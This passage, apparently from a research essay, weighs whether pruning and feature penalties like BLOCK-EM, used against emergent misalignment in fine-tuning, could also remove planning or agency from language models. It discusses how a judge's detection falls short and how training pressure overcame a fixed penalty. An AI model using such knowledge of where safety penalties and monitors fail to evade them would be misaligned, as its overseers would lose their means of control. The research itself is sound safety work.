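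The results for more realistic networks are less conclusive. The researchers compared pruning with *distillation*, in which a small network learns to copy a large one's outputs on the chosen task. For recognizing even digits, pruning produced smaller networks that still got 97% right. For predicting Python code, pruning a language model with a billion weights and then retraining it on code took less data than distilling a small model or training one from scratch. Pruning neurons at random worked about as well as pruning the ones that seemed least important, so the model didn't appear to have a separate set of neurons for Python.

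Michaud and colleagues showed that developers can make smaller models that do one job well, but they did not test whether the pruned models had lost their other abilities.

### How far this applies to agency

Penalties on emergent misalignment had a recognizable target, since a judge can read an answer and decide, with some error, whether it is harmful. But the judge can't tell from the answer whether the model used search to produce it.

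The researchers could also find relevant features in advance. Nadaf did this by comparing a pair of instructions, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu by comparing a model before and after the harmful training. No equally good comparison exists for agency. Comparing a language model before and after training on long tasks would have the same problem as a probe for planning, because the two versions would also differ in general competence. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that traits it classes as agentic were already part of the normal behaviour of both models it examined. These are character traits, not evidence of an internal search, but they suggest that a comparison before and after fine-tuning could miss much of what developers want to find.

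Steering tests like those of Ustaomeroglu and Qu might help. Researchers can already change the route a Sokoban network follows, so they could select features by whether changing them alters a plan. For a general-purpose model, they would first need tasks that let them tell a changed plan from a loss of skill.

Whether the task needs the penalized structure matters even more. A model can give bad financial advice without being malicious about everything else, and a network can solve one switch puzzle without remembering another, so removing the extra breadth did little harm to performance on the training task. Agency is similar only when the job doesn't benefit from planning, as with reading addresses on envelopes. If the job is to write large programs or run experiments, the training pressure to restore planning would probably be much stronger than the pressure to restore emergent misalignment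 was. Even that weaker pressure overcame a fixed penalty within a few passes through the data.

BLOCK-EM also compares each feature with its value in the original model. A similar penalty on planning could stop fine-tuning from making a model more agent-like, but it wouldn't remove planning the model had already learned. To narrow an existing general-purpose model, developers would need something closer to the method of Michaud and colleagues, who remove whatever the chosen task doesn't use. They expect this to be possible in principle if a model's generality comes from a large collection of specialized circuits. If generality comes from a single algorithm, it might be hard to make a narrow model as capable as a general one, because the chosen task would depend on the same algorithm as everything else.
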